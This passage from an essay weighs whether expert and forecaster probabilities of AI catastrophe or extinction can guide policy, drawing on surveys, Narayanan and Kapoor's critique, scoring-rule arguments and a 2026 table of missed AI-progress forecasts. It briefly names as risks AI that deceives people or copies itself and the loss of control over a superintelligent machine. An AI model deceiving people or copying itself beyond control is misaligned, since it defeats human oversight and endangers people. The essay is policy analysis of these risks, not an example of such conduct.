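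Without new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With new safeguards, five risks remained above 10 percent, including AI with dangerous capabilities such as deceiving people, designing weapons or copying itself. The experts put that risk at 21.5 percent without new safeguards, so they estimated that safeguards would reduce it by at most a little more than half.

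This is useful evidence that experts think precautions would help, but it cannot supply the inputs for Jones's model of safety spending. The study's threshold for a catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, is far below extinction. The experts also judged a package of measures, so their answers do not show what any one measure achieves or how much risk a given amount of money would remove.

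The AI Futures Project judges that a specific policy would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Under this policy, outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's AI, and the government would set a limit. The cumulative hazard, −ln(1 − p), would fall by 63 percent, from 1.39 to 0.51. These numbers are one group's judgments in a worked example, and the paper uses them only as illustrative inputs.

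Asking more forecasters about specific policies might not produce reliable answers. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, explains that a conditional forecast can differ from a causal one. If forecasters expect more disasters when governments restrict AI, they may think restrictions are harmful, or they may think governments will act only after AI has become visibly dangerous. Alexander reports that AI forecasting systems now equal or beat the best people at ordinary questions, but that such systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when FRI tested them about a year earlier.

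Climate experts had an easier task in one respect, because they could describe business as usual with a single number, the growth rate of emissions. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay points out that AI has no such baseline. Companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development, so nobody can clearly separate progress in AI from efforts to make it safe.

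### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should not base policy on estimates of extinction risk from AI. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it can't do so with a probability unless the forecaster can explain where it came from. They consider whether forecasters could derive one from past cases or from theory, and conclude that they can do neither.

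An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species and with the industrial revolution, but neither comparison shows whether people will lose control of a superintelligent machine. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the two kinds of forecast differ only in degree, since a forecaster always has to choose which past cases are relevant. Loose comparisons may still provide some evidence, though hardly enough to decide between estimates of 0.38 and 3 percent.

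Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has hit the Earth in recorded history, but scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. No comparable theory exists for AI extinction risk.

That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers." Shendruk objects that the Anthropic figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting platform Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that assigning probabilities to such events is useful and can help policymakers. One of her reasons is that numerical forecasts make it possible to see who predicts AI progress accurately. This works for questions that will be answered in the next few years, but if extinction happened,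 nobody would be left to score the forecasts of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that a good record on other questions could not show whom to trust on AI risk. One forecaster always reports the true probability of an event. Another does the same but never gives a number below 1 percent, and so greatly exaggerates one-in-a-million risks. With a standard logarithmic scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first forecaster scores higher.

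The number is this large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, which adds a lot of luck to the comparison. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough. Testing people on rare events is therefore difficult but not hopeless. But skill at predicting other rare events may not carry over to AI.

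Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring penalizes forecasters without limit for assigning zero probability to something that happens, which encourages them to answer high when they are unsure. These are plausible reasons to adjust the estimates downward, but they do not show by how much. Narayanan and Kapoor also see reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but they find these less persuasive and leave them aside because people use high estimates to justify restrictions.

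Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase the danger. Another reader objects in a comment that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would make it worse. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who want to limit freedom. But a company that develops dangerous AI also imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, so the burden may not belong only to those who want restrictions. A government that declines to estimate δ still has to choose a policy.

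### Forecasters' record on AI progress

Many AI forecasts have now come due. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened, including his own:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 percent of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
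| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The last row refers to problems like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a $1 million reward each. The forecast comes from the 2024 edition of the AI Impacts survey, which had more than 1,000 respondents. According to Alexander, as late as the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of these problems that year.

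Superforecasters and the general public underestimated recent AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. This weakens one of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments, that superforecasters deserve more trust than AI experts because research in other fields has found that training in forecasting matters more than knowledge of the subject. However, the evidence is weaker than the number of missed forecasts suggests. Most of the questions depend on how fast AI improves, so anyone who misjudged that would have missed several of them at once.

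A good record of predicting AI progress does not establish that someone can predict extinction. AI would cause extinction only if it were capable enough, its own goals or those of its users threatened people, safeguards failed, and nobody stopped it in time. Test scores and revenue provide little evidence about the last three conditions. Forecasters can also be wrong about what AI will be able to do and right about its effects on society. Todd notes that he and most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

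The record does matter indirectly, because experts think faster progress is more dangerous. The median expert in FRI's 2026 survey put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5 percent if progress is rapid and 1 percent if it is slow. For someone who gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance and slow progress an 80 percent chance, the overall probability is 0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 1%, or 1.8 percent. If the surprises of the past 18 months lead that person to reverse the two weights, it rises to 4.2 percent. Todd's evidence is a good reason to give rapid progress more weight, but it cannot show whether the 5 percent and 1 percent figures are right.
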